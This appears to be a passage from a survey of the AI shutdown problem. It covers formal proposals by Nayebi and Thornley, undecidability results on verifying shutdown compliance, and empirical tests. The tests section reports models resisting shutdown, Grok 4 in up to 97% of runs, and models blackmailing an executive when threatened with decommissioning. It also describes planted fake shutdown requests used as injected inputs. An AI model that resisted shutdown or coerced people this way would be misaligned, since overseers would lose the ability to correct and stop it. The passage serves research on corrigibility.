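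The agent also has some reason to influence the person's decision. Among the true messages with the least impact, it chooses the one with the highest expected task utility, which depends on how likely the message is to win approval. A robot could therefore mention the breakfast it will bring and leave out the wet floor, unless the caution utility penalises that message.

### What a strict ranking requires

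Nayebi calls the combination "lexicographic", after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Likewise, a strictly lexicographic agent uses its second utility only when two options tie exactly on the first.

No program can always carry out this rule for computable reals, because no program can always tell whether two of them are equal. Exact ties may also be so rare that the task hardly ever affects what the robot does. For example, if standing guard made the switch a trillionth more reliable, the robot would stand guard and never fetch coffee.

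Nayebi's weighted sum avoids testing for a tie. Deference and truthfulness each jump between −1 and +1, so two options can't differ on them by a tiny amount. For caution, the proof assumes that the penalty takes only finitely many values, so there is a smallest penalty above 0. This assumption replaces a tolerance. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no positive weight on the task would satisfy the conditions. The caution weight must be more than 200 times the task weight if the smallest penalty is 0.1, and more than 20,000 times if it is 0.001.

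A designer who wanted a strict ranking could treat small differences in safety as ties, but this can produce circular preferences. Take a tolerance of 0.007 and three plans:

| Plan | Chance that the switch works | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 12 |
| B | 0.995 | 11 |
| C | 1.000 | 10 |

The robot prefers A to B and B to C, because each pair ties on safety and the preferred plan has the higher task value. But it prefers C to A, because C is safer by 0.010. The designer can remove this cycle by having the robot find the safest plan, keep every plan whose safety is within the tolerance of that plan's, and choose the one with the highest task value. The robot then chooses B. If C is unavailable, it chooses A, so its preference between A and B depends on which other plans are available. This violates Option Set Independence, one of the premises of Thornley's theorems.

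In theory, a single utility function can reproduce a strict ranking that puts safety first if safety and task utilities are computable reals, but not if they can be any real numbers. With all real numbers, each safety value would need its own separate interval to distinguish task values. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions. Pairs of computable reals, however, can be put in one numbered list. Giving each pair in turn a fraction that orders it correctly among the earlier pairs produces a utility function for the whole ranking.

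But no program can compute this function. At any given level of safety, it must give task value 1 a higher number than task value 0. An option with even slightly less safety must score below both, even if its task value is 1. The function therefore jumps, but computable functions of real numbers are continuous. The function also fails for gambles. Under a strict ranking, no task gain makes up for even the smallest loss of expected safety, and averages of a single utility can't reproduce this.

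### Learned utilities and repeated rounds

A real agent has to learn the five utilities and may learn them wrongly. Nayebi therefore bounds the chance of failure, meaning that the agent acts or switches off without approval, lies, or has an avoidable impact. The bounds allow for model error, which is the largest difference between the learned total utility and the true one, and control error, which is how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

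For a single round, the chance of failure is at most

(control error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the three Δs are the margins by which deference, truthfulness and caution outweigh what the agent could gain by violating them. The example weights give margins of 280, 480 and 10. If both errors are 0.02, the chance of failure is at most about 1.1%. But the total can vary by about 3,000, so a model error of 0.02 is roughly one part in 150,000. The theorem also requires this accuracy for every possible history. The paper's abstract speaks of mean squared error, which can be small even if the agent is badly wrong about a few rare situations.

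Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. It assumes that every new agent inherits the five utilities, so it meets the requirement about successors by construction. It bounds the chance of any failure over the whole run, but only under narrow conditions.

Each margin must exceed what the agent could gain in later rounds by misbehaving now. With a discount factor γ, this gain can be as large as 2Rγ / (1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward in a round. Nayebi argues that if γ is low enough (below 1/3 in the best case), a designer can meet this condition by raising the weights, and must otherwise clip the rewards. The ordering of the weights lowers the limit to 1/9, so the agent must be very impatient. The margin for caution is at most the caution weight, while R is more than four times that weight because three other weights are larger.

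The bound also weakens quickly over time because it contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. For γ = 0.1, this factor is 11,111 after five rounds, so the errors must be correspondingly small.

Theorem 3 has two further parts. The first measures loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete loss. If no failure occurs, the probability that this value ever exceeds λ during T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, the bound is 96%, which rules out very little. The second part guarantees a net benefit to people if the errors are small enough and the worst expected task utility in safe rounds is at least B. Because B is the upper limit on task utility, the utility condition holds only if every safe round has expected task utility B, and the formula then requires the errors to be zero.

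Nayebi considers the remaining task, estimating five signals well, an ordinary machine-learning problem. For a language model, the deference signal could be the probability of producing a stop marker, and the truthfulness signal could come from checking statements against retrieved documents. Developers can test separate signals one at a time, which they can't do with a single learned reward. But Nayebi acknowledges that the truthfulness and caution signals work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data. The design also shares the drawback Carey found in letting people break ties, which is that an agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy.

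### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's theorems suggest another solution, which is to give up Completeness. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer whichever of two 50-step runs has it doing more work, but it has no preference between a 50-step run and a 20-step run, whatever it achieves in either.

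This is a preferential gap, not an exact tie, and unlike the gap that a tolerance creates, it has no size limit. If a short run achieves work worth 4 and a long run achieves work worth 10, the agent has no preference between them, even if the long run's value rises to 10.01 or 1,000. No single utility function can represent this, because the number it gives the short run would have to equal the different numbers it gives long runs of different value.

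The agent can also determine when it should have no preference, because lengths are whole numbers and a program can always check whether two whole numbers are equal. This part of the proposal therefore avoids the difficulty of detecting ties between computable reals.

Thornley defines lacking a preference between options as choosing between them at random. He argues that the agent still won't resist shutdown at random, even though resisting makes a long run more likely. A competent agent doesn't choose between runs of guaranteed length, because Leave and Prevent can each lead to a short or a long run, with different probabilities. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. A diner who doesn't mind which of two soups arrives, for example, won't tip the waiter to influence the choice.

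Suppose someone presses the button halfway through the errand, when the robot has done work worth 4. Prevent reduces the value by 1 in both cases.

| Option | Work if pressed | Work if not pressed | Chance of a press | Ordinary expected utility | Expected utility with the chance fixed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 7.6 | **7.6** |
| Prevent | 3 | 9 | 0.01 | **8.94** | 6.6 |

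An ordinary maximiser prevents the stop button from being pressed. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Leave is better in both comparisons, so the agent chooses it.

If one option is better for short runs and another for long ones, the agent needs a stronger rule. Thornley proposes that it act like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. Suppose hurrying yields a utility of 6 if someone presses the button and 9 if nobody does. With the chance of a press fixed at 0.4, hurrying has an expected utility of 7.8, so the robot hurries if no other option scores higher. Unlike a robot with utility indifference, which plans as if nobody will press the button, this robot takes the possibility of being stopped into account.

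The robot still locks the door if doing so improves the work by 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button. Thornley regards such resistance as accidental, and recommends giving people several ways to shut an agent down so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. The agent must also detect the utility lost by resisting. If that loss is smaller than its tolerance, it may treat Leave and Prevent as tied.

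Rigged gambles can also mislead the agent. Suppose the gamble yields 13 on heads and 0 on tails, and an arm presses the button on tails. The long run is worth 13 and the short run 0. With the chance of a press fixed at 0.4, the agent values the gamble at 7.8 and prefers it to Leave, although the gamble's true average is only 6.5. Thornley expects such cases to cause few problems in practice. He argues that the agent won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people will usually notice in time to stop it.

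Critics also worry that a trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off than when it started, and that the agent might fill in its missing preferences to prevent this. Thornley replies that the agent can instead prevent it by making a plan at the start and keeping to it.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley and his co-authors use a reward called DReST to train an agent to have no preference between run lengths. The agent goes through a series of short runs and earns less each time it repeats a length. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to choose at random.

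Suppose there are two lengths, a perfect run earns 1, and each repetition of a length reduces the reward for that length by 10%. Over ten runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 6.51, while one that chooses each length with probability one half earns 8.03 on average.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to deep reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The reinforcement-learning agents move around small grids, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the run. As Thorstad explains, the researchers score them in two ways. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

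Neutrality = −Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length).

When there are two possible run lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each equally often, about 0.47 if it splits its choices 90–10, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects in a run divided by the most it could expect to collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The trained agents and the language models all came close to the maximum on both measures. Cullen and colleagues report that, on a separate test set, the trained agents' usefulness was 11% higher than that of ordinary agents with the standard training algorithm PPO, and 18% higher with another, A2C.

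The researchers then tested the language models on a kind of task that was not in their training, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* identifies two of the models as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after training |
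|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown. After training, the models would almost never do so if they always gave their most likely answer. If they chose answers at random according to the probabilities they assign, as language models often do, Qwen would give something up in three cases out of ten and Llama in nearly a quarter.

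A forum version, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, compares four language models with models trained on a conventional reward. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower. In a follow-up test where the models could expect to gain little from influencing shutdown, it was 17 to 27 points lower.

### The price of neutrality and the limits of small environments

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose a run lasts two steps and offers one coin, but pressing the delay button adds three steps and lets the agent collect two coins instead. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets 2. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 1.5 on average. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. The neutral agent would still have a perfect usefulness score, because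 the score compares agents only on runs of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thornley's reply about resisting at random also applies here. Outside such simple grids, every action leaves some chance of each run length, so the agent doesn't choose at random between short and long runs. It takes their probabilities as given and does as well as it can within each length. It still won't give up anything to keep itself running, which is what the design is for if a person is about to press the button. But if a flat battery counts as shutdown, the robot won't make a detour to recharge either, so the designer has to specify which endings the robot should be neutral about.

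It is also unclear whether the training carries over from small environments to capable agents in the real world. Thornley raised the same doubt about training agents not to interfere with buttons. An agent trained on grids may have learned only to vary its route when it sees coins and a delay button, without learning anything about shutdown in general.

Thornley answers that neutrality is simpler to learn. Whether an action counts as manipulation depends on what people want, but the length of a run doesn't, and networks tend to learn simple rules more easily. The tests on new grids and on the unfamiliar shutdown task give him some support, because the training had an effect beyond the cases it used. But in the shutdown task, which was run on models with about eight billion parameters, training only about halved the probability of paying to influence shutdown.

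## Whether a program can check that an agent will allow shutdown

A designer who has given an agent computable utilities may still want a program that checks whether the agent will ever interfere with its stop button. Computable utilities don't make such a program possible. They let the agent work out the value of each option when it has to choose, but the program would have to account for every choice the agent will ever make.

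For any program P, we can define a robot that runs P for one more step each time it makes a decision. Leaving the button alone is always worth 0 to the robot. At its nth decision, blocking the button is worth 1 if P has halted by step n, and −1 if it hasn't. The robot can calculate these utilities exactly, and it blocks the button at some point if and only if P halts. A checker that gave the right answer for every robot of this kind would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The two utilities always differ by 1, so allowing a tolerance when comparing them doesn't help.

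An agent's behaviour can be easy to check even when its utilities are uncomputable. Let s be the uncomputable sum built from the halting problem. After the button is pressed, a maximiser that assigns utility s + 1 to shutting down and s to everything else will shut down. We can tell this without knowing s, because s + 1 is always greater than s.

### Rice's theorem and its scope

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

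For a stop button, the property might be that the program outputs "shut down" when its input is "pressed". Given a program Q that has this property and any program P, one can build a new program that first runs P, discards the result, and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if P halts, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. A checker for this property would therefore also determine whether P halts.

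The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is to output "shut down" obeys. Fox (2024) stresses this point in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He also responds to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people or could be contained. Fox replies that Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, while people may also care about how it computes. He calls a trait semantic if machines that compute the same function always either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Running time is syntactic, and so is having exactly ten internal states, which a checker can verify by counting. Fox concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

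No program can check, for every agent, whether it will shut down within a second of any press of its stop button. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly, because this property depends on running time. But the robot that blocks its button when P halts has the property only if P never halts, so a general checker would have to solve the halting problem.

Syntactic traits are more useful as sufficient conditions. A checker could accept only robots whose code has a standard outer loop that reads the button before every motor command and halts after a press. The programming language would have to prevent the rest of the code from altering the loop. The checker would reject many obedient robots that work differently, but every robot it accepted would obey a press.

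### Nayebi's result on modified agents

Nayebi would build his five utilities into the agent and every agent it creates, but an attacker might overwrite them. He therefore asks whether a program could examine an agent and its environment after such an attack and determine whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Violations include interfering with the switch and creating a subordinate that does so. Nayebi proves that no program can check this correctly for every agent and environment. His proof uses an agent that takes one forbidden action if a given program halts and otherwise does nothing.

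A checker can still confirm every violation by simulating the agent for longer and longer. What it can't always do is confirm that an agent is safe, because a violation might come after the simulation so far. (A corollary in the paper has this the wrong way round, although the formula in its proof is right.)

The same corollary concerns scalable oversight, in which people use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, for example by having two systems debate. Nayebi treats the oversight method as an oracle and shows that the question remains undecidable for agents that can consult the same oracle. The result doesn't cover a checker with an oracle that the agent lacks. A halting oracle would settle the question for any ordinary program, but nobody can build one.

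Nayebi sees three options for designers: restrict agents to a class that a program can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. He doubts that people will restrict their agents, although his 2026 workshop paper notes that his own utilities already impose such a restriction in effect. He chooses the other two options and limits the check to a fixed number of steps, H.

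The checker simulates the agent for H steps, records whether a violation occurs, and adds random noise to protect the privacy of the data. It repeats this and reports "safe" if the average is below 1/4. The number of runs grows with log(2/δ)/ε², where a smaller ε gives more privacy and δ is the accepted chance of a bad estimate. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the number of runs is about 530 times a constant. The total time is polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's code if H is too.

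However, this test doesn't establish what Nayebi claims. He defines an agent as safe if its chance of a violation within H steps is exactly 0, but a robot that blocks its button in one run out of a hundred would almost certainly pass. A stricter test would remove the noise and reject any robot with a recorded violation, but 300 clean runs would still show only that the chance of a violation is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs. To establish that the chance is exactly 0 without a proof, the checker might have to try every possible history. With two possible observations at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ histories.

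The check also needs an accurate simulation of the environment, including the people in it, and a way to recognise violations. Nayebi says that developers need not disclose a model's weights to the verifier, but the verifier in his proof runs the agent, so it needs at least some way to do that. The definition of a violation must also cover only events up to step H. If it includes creating a subordinate that disobeys at any later time, the question becomes undecidable again. With this limit, a robot that waits until step H + 1 to block its button passes the check.

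### Building agents from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no checker works for every program and suggest restricting which programs people build. Designers would start with a finite set of components they had proved safe and combine them only through operations proved to preserve safety. This could produce infinitely many different systems, each with a proof that it is safe.

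The paper's main example is a neural network. Each layer performs a fixed number of operations, so any network with finitely many layers finishes. If the input has L bits, a checker can always get an answer by trying all 2ᴸ inputs, but there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 100 pixels.

An easier method is to run a judge program after the network. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one the judge accepts. Once someone presses the button, the judge could reject every output except "shut down", which would make it a software version of the hard-wired switch, and nobody would have to examine the network. To prevent interference before the button is pressed, the judge would also have to reject commands such as locking the door, so the designer would still need to define interference.

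Agents built on language models run a network in a loop, which removes the guarantee that the whole system will finish. Melo and colleagues propose restoring that guarantee with a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one. Another option is a utility function whose penalty for running past a deadline is larger than any utility the system could gain.

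The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), claims too much. The robot that runs P finishes every decision, but whether it ever blocks its button is undecidable because the number of decisions is unlimited. A limit on the total number of steps does make the question decidable, since the machine can then read only a limited amount of input. But a machine that will stop at midnight may still resist being stopped at noon. In the errand, a deadline that falls after the coffee arrives changes none of the numbers, so the robot still chooses Prevent. The 2024 version acknowledges that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee alignment.

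Real computers have finite memory, so a larger computer could in principle always check whether an agent running on one will allow shutdown. But a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues propose a limit of about 2^80 steps, which they call tractable. Running 2^80 steps at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

Safety around stop buttons is also harder to preserve than halting when designers combine parts. Two robots may each obey their own button and leave it alone, but park in front of each other's buttons. A separate proof about each robot doesn't rule this out, so the designer needs another proof about the pair.

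### The claimed conflict between generality and certification

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broader claim that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

In this argument, self-modification is a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Suppose the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and doesn't turn a program that never outputs anything into a safe one. Suppose also that the next version's behaviour depends only on what the current version computes. Then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

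The theorem doesn't support the broader claim because it concerns all programs at once, while the claim concerns each system separately. For example, a rule might add a recipe to every robot's memory and make any robot with its maintenance flag on ignore the stop button, without ever changing the flag. No algorithm can determine for every robot whether the rule will change how it responds to the button, because a robot's flag might depend on whether P halts. But if a robot starts out obedient with its flag off, a short proof by induction shows that it will always obey the button, even as it keeps learning recipes forever.

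Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, but argues that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. In the recipe example, only the flag and the response to the button have to stay fixed.

The preprint also objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues. It cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. So although a program can check one finite machine, no algorithm can check arbitrary safety statements across machines of every finite size. This is correct, but a designer needs to prove only one such statement. If the machine's memory has a fixed limit, there are only finitely many configurations to check.

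According to another theorem in the preprint, a checker that observes a finite set of behaviours and accepts any system that behaves correctly in all of them will always accept some unsafe system. For example, a robot might obey the first thousand presses of the stop button and ignore the next. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code and verifies a proof.

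A small program can verify each line of a proof, however capable the agent that wrote it. This also weakens the preprint's argument that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the agent and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme of this kind, called proof-carrying code, and identifies its real drawback, which is that the agent can't take a safe action if the proof that it's safe would be too complex for the checker.

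*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the work of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But an agent can be unpredictable in other respects and still obey its stop button. Suppose a robot runs any program its owner gives it, one instruction at a time, and checks the button between instructions. Nobody can always predict whether the owner's program will finish, but pressing the button will always stop the robot before the next instruction.

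### Proofs for a general solution

A general solution has to produce safe agents, but it doesn't have to recognise every safe agent. A single theorem about the operator T can cover all the base utilities T accepts, and Holtman's and Hudson's proofs have this form. If a designer submits an agent with its base utility, a checker can generate T's output for that base utility and compare it with the agent's code, and this comparison of two texts always finishes.

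But no program can decide whether every proposed operator is a general solution, so each proposal needs its own proof. A working operator can be altered to return the base utility untransformed if a given program P halts in fewer steps than the base utility's description has symbols. The altered operator is a general solution if and only if P never halts, and no program can decide that for every P.

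Some agents may be safe even though the formal system their designer uses contains no proof of it. Suppose a robot searches for a contradiction in a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and blocks its button if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the robot never blocks the button. But Gödel showed that nobody can prove such a system's consistency within the system, so nobody can prove the robot's safety within it either. A designer can avoid this problem by building a different robot.

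A proof about maximisers of T(U_N) applies to a trained neural network only if someone shows that the network behaves enough like such a maximiser for the proof to hold. Nayebi says that his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Designers can still prove facts about the ordinary code around a network, such as the loop that reads the button, but these proofs guarantee only what the system does after the button is pressed.

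## What tests on trained systems show

A language model is a neural network, which uses a huge set of numbers called weights to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. An agent built on such a model runs it in a loop and carries out the commands it produces. The model contains no line of code that gives shutdown a value of 1 or an errand a value of 10, so it isn't obvious where in such a system an operator on utility functions would go.

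### What a transformation could change

The reward used in training is the closest thing to a written utility function. A program calculates it, so a designer can apply an operator to it. But the operator's guarantee no longer holds, because training only makes the network more likely to do what earned reward in the training episodes. Utility indifference, for example, changes the reward only in episodes where someone presses the button. If no training episode includes a press, the transformed reward equals the base reward throughout training, and the designer gets the same network as without the operator. Thorstad, who doubts that the theorems forecast what real systems will do, welcomes proposals to include many shutdown requests in training.

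Training also blurs small differences in reward. If the reward for an option varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 4, telling averages of 10 and 10.01 apart would take more than a million episodes of each option. In effect, training has a tolerance that nobody set, and for differences below it, the network's behaviour depends on chance and on what it learned earlier. The rewards are ordinary computer numbers, which are fractions, so requiring computable reals would make no difference here.

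A designer could instead add a planner, a separate program that scores several possible actions and picks the best. The planner's utility function is explicit, so the default and tolerance described earlier would work as intended. But the planner only chooses among the options it receives. If a language model proposes those options and predicts their results, the transformation doesn't affect how the model makes its proposals or predictions. The model might propose "keep the corridor clear", which the planner scores highly, and then carry it out by locking the door. Many agents have no planner, because the language model produces each command directly.

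The remaining possibility is to infer a utility function from the system's choices, as Benavoli's robot did with a person's choices between risottos. But that function only describes the network, so transforming it doesn't change what the network does unless the designer then uses it as a reward or in a planner. There may also be no stable function to find. The forum post *Stated values, revealed habits* warns that equating a model's measured tendencies with preferences or values can mislead, and recommends thinking of them as habits.

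### Palisade's shutdown tests

Much of the debate about real systems concerns a September 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The study tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model bypassed the shutdown and kept working.

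Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when given no instruction about it. When the user's message asked the model to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with those in News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

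| Instruction to allow shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| In the user's message | 72% |
| Clarified: even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Clarified: above any other instruction | 2% |
| Moved to the system prompt | 97% |

The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and models are supposed to give it more weight than that message. But *The Law of Stop* notes that moving the instruction there made models consistently more likely to resist.

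The first row fits the errand example, since the model's only given goal is to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that. The last row is harder to explain with a fixed utility function over outcomes. An agent with such a function would act the same way wherever the instruction appears, unless its position changes what the agent believes will happen.

Thorstad gives several reasons for caution. Resistance in this test did no significant harm, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do if continuing meant catastrophe. The study used only one kind of task. Once the models were told to allow shutdown, Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance.

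### Survival drive or unclear instructions

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that the models in Palisade's tests were asked for two conflicting things and couldn't tell which mattered more. This is a simpler explanation than the one some people drew from the results, that models were developing a will to survive.

The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. The team's compliance measure was stricter than Palisade's. A run counted as compliant only if Gemini's next step was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

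| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume they had to find a way to take the key without ending the game.

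With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, out of 500 each. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent check of o4-mini using Palisade's code. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

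Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports Palisade's reply that unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation". Some models had resisted even when told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, has taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions, but says that this needs further work. However, when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

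The two explanations are compatible. An unclear instruction allows more than one response, and training may determine which one the model gives. If Palisade is right about the cause, the training reward is the natural function to transform.

Neither explanation requires a survival drive, but the stop-button argument doesn't require one either, since its agent resists shutdown only for the sake of its task. That argument also predicts the result in the last row of DeepMind's table, where the task is already finished. One commenter on DeepMind's post thought the models probably did recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. He expected that balance to shift as developers trained models on longer tasks.

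Another participant replied that a goal the model receives in its instructions differs in an important way from one it carries between conversations. If models reliably obey a sentence that puts shutdown first, developers can add it to every task, but it may not work on a model that has acquired a goal of its own in training. The first commenter doubted that this difference matters much, because systems with many kinds of temporary goals would still tend to protect themselves. Both agreed that Palisade's experiment doesn't show a lasting goal. A DeepMind researcher expected more resistance if shutdown conflicted with a goal instilled by training, but the experiment didn't test this.

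### Changing the circumstances to find the cause

How often a model resists shutdown can't settle the dispute over why it resists, because different causes can produce the same rate. If a developer changes a model's training and it then interferes with shutdown less often, it may have become less inclined to preserve itself, or only less inclined to interfere with procedures that people have set up. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing cases where interfering would change the outcome with cases where it wouldn't. A model that interferes to keep itself running should do so less often when interfering is useless.

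Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested 23 models for misaligned behaviour in 11 simulated environments, collecting over 600,000 samples. In one environment, an office assistant could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using it. The researchers varied twelve features of the situations independently. They called six of them strategic because they change what a goal-directed agent would gain from misbehaving. These included a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and people's goals. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

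UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic and non-strategic features had about equal influence. The four largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Threatening to replace or restrict the model was not among them. A stated goal or a goal conflict had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate of misbehaviour to about 14%. The institute concludes that models behave partly as if they were pursuing goals at odds with their users, but also respond to things that a purely goal-driven account doesn't predict. It adds that testing different features might have produced a different split.

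Selection bias can distort such studies. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour at first, and had to alter their environments to produce some. If a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario until a threatened model misbehaves, almost any further change will probably reduce the misbehaviour, because the researcher kept the scenario for its unusually high rate. A drop after the threat is removed is therefore weak evidence that the threat was the cause. To reduce this bias, the team tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

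The same caution applies to a study by the AI company Anthropic. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models in a simulated company, when threatened with decommissioning, blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. This comes closer than Palisade's test to testing the second requirement, which forbids preventing a press, because the models acted before anyone had shut them down. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's researchers had adjusted their scenario to elicit such behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of behaviour when people used its Claude models. Fortune also cites a British think tank that examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases, about 0.4%, of systems acting deceptively or against users' intentions, whether or not shutdown was involved.

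### Tests of 2026 models

The newest figures come from *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), which Thornley co-wrote. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut them off partway, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on three sets of recordings, covering software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). With 50 recordings or tasks from each set, six wordings of the request and ten places to insert it, they ran 63,000 tests.

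A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers also ran a smaller version without this check. Separately, they planted false shutdown requests, which a model should ignore, in files and query results that it read while working. The table shows how often each model failed to stop on genuine requests, and how many of the 32 planted requests stopped it.

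| Model | Software repairs, with check | Command line, with check | Developers' sessions, with check | Command line, without check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
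| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4 resisted in 93% of Palisade's uninstructed runs, while Grok 4.6 failed to stop in under 1% of the *ShutdownMod* tests. The set-ups differ too much for this comparison to measure progress. Palisade's models had to take the step that triggered their own shutdown, whereas models in *ShutdownMod* only have to give a one-word reply and are given clear rules for responding.

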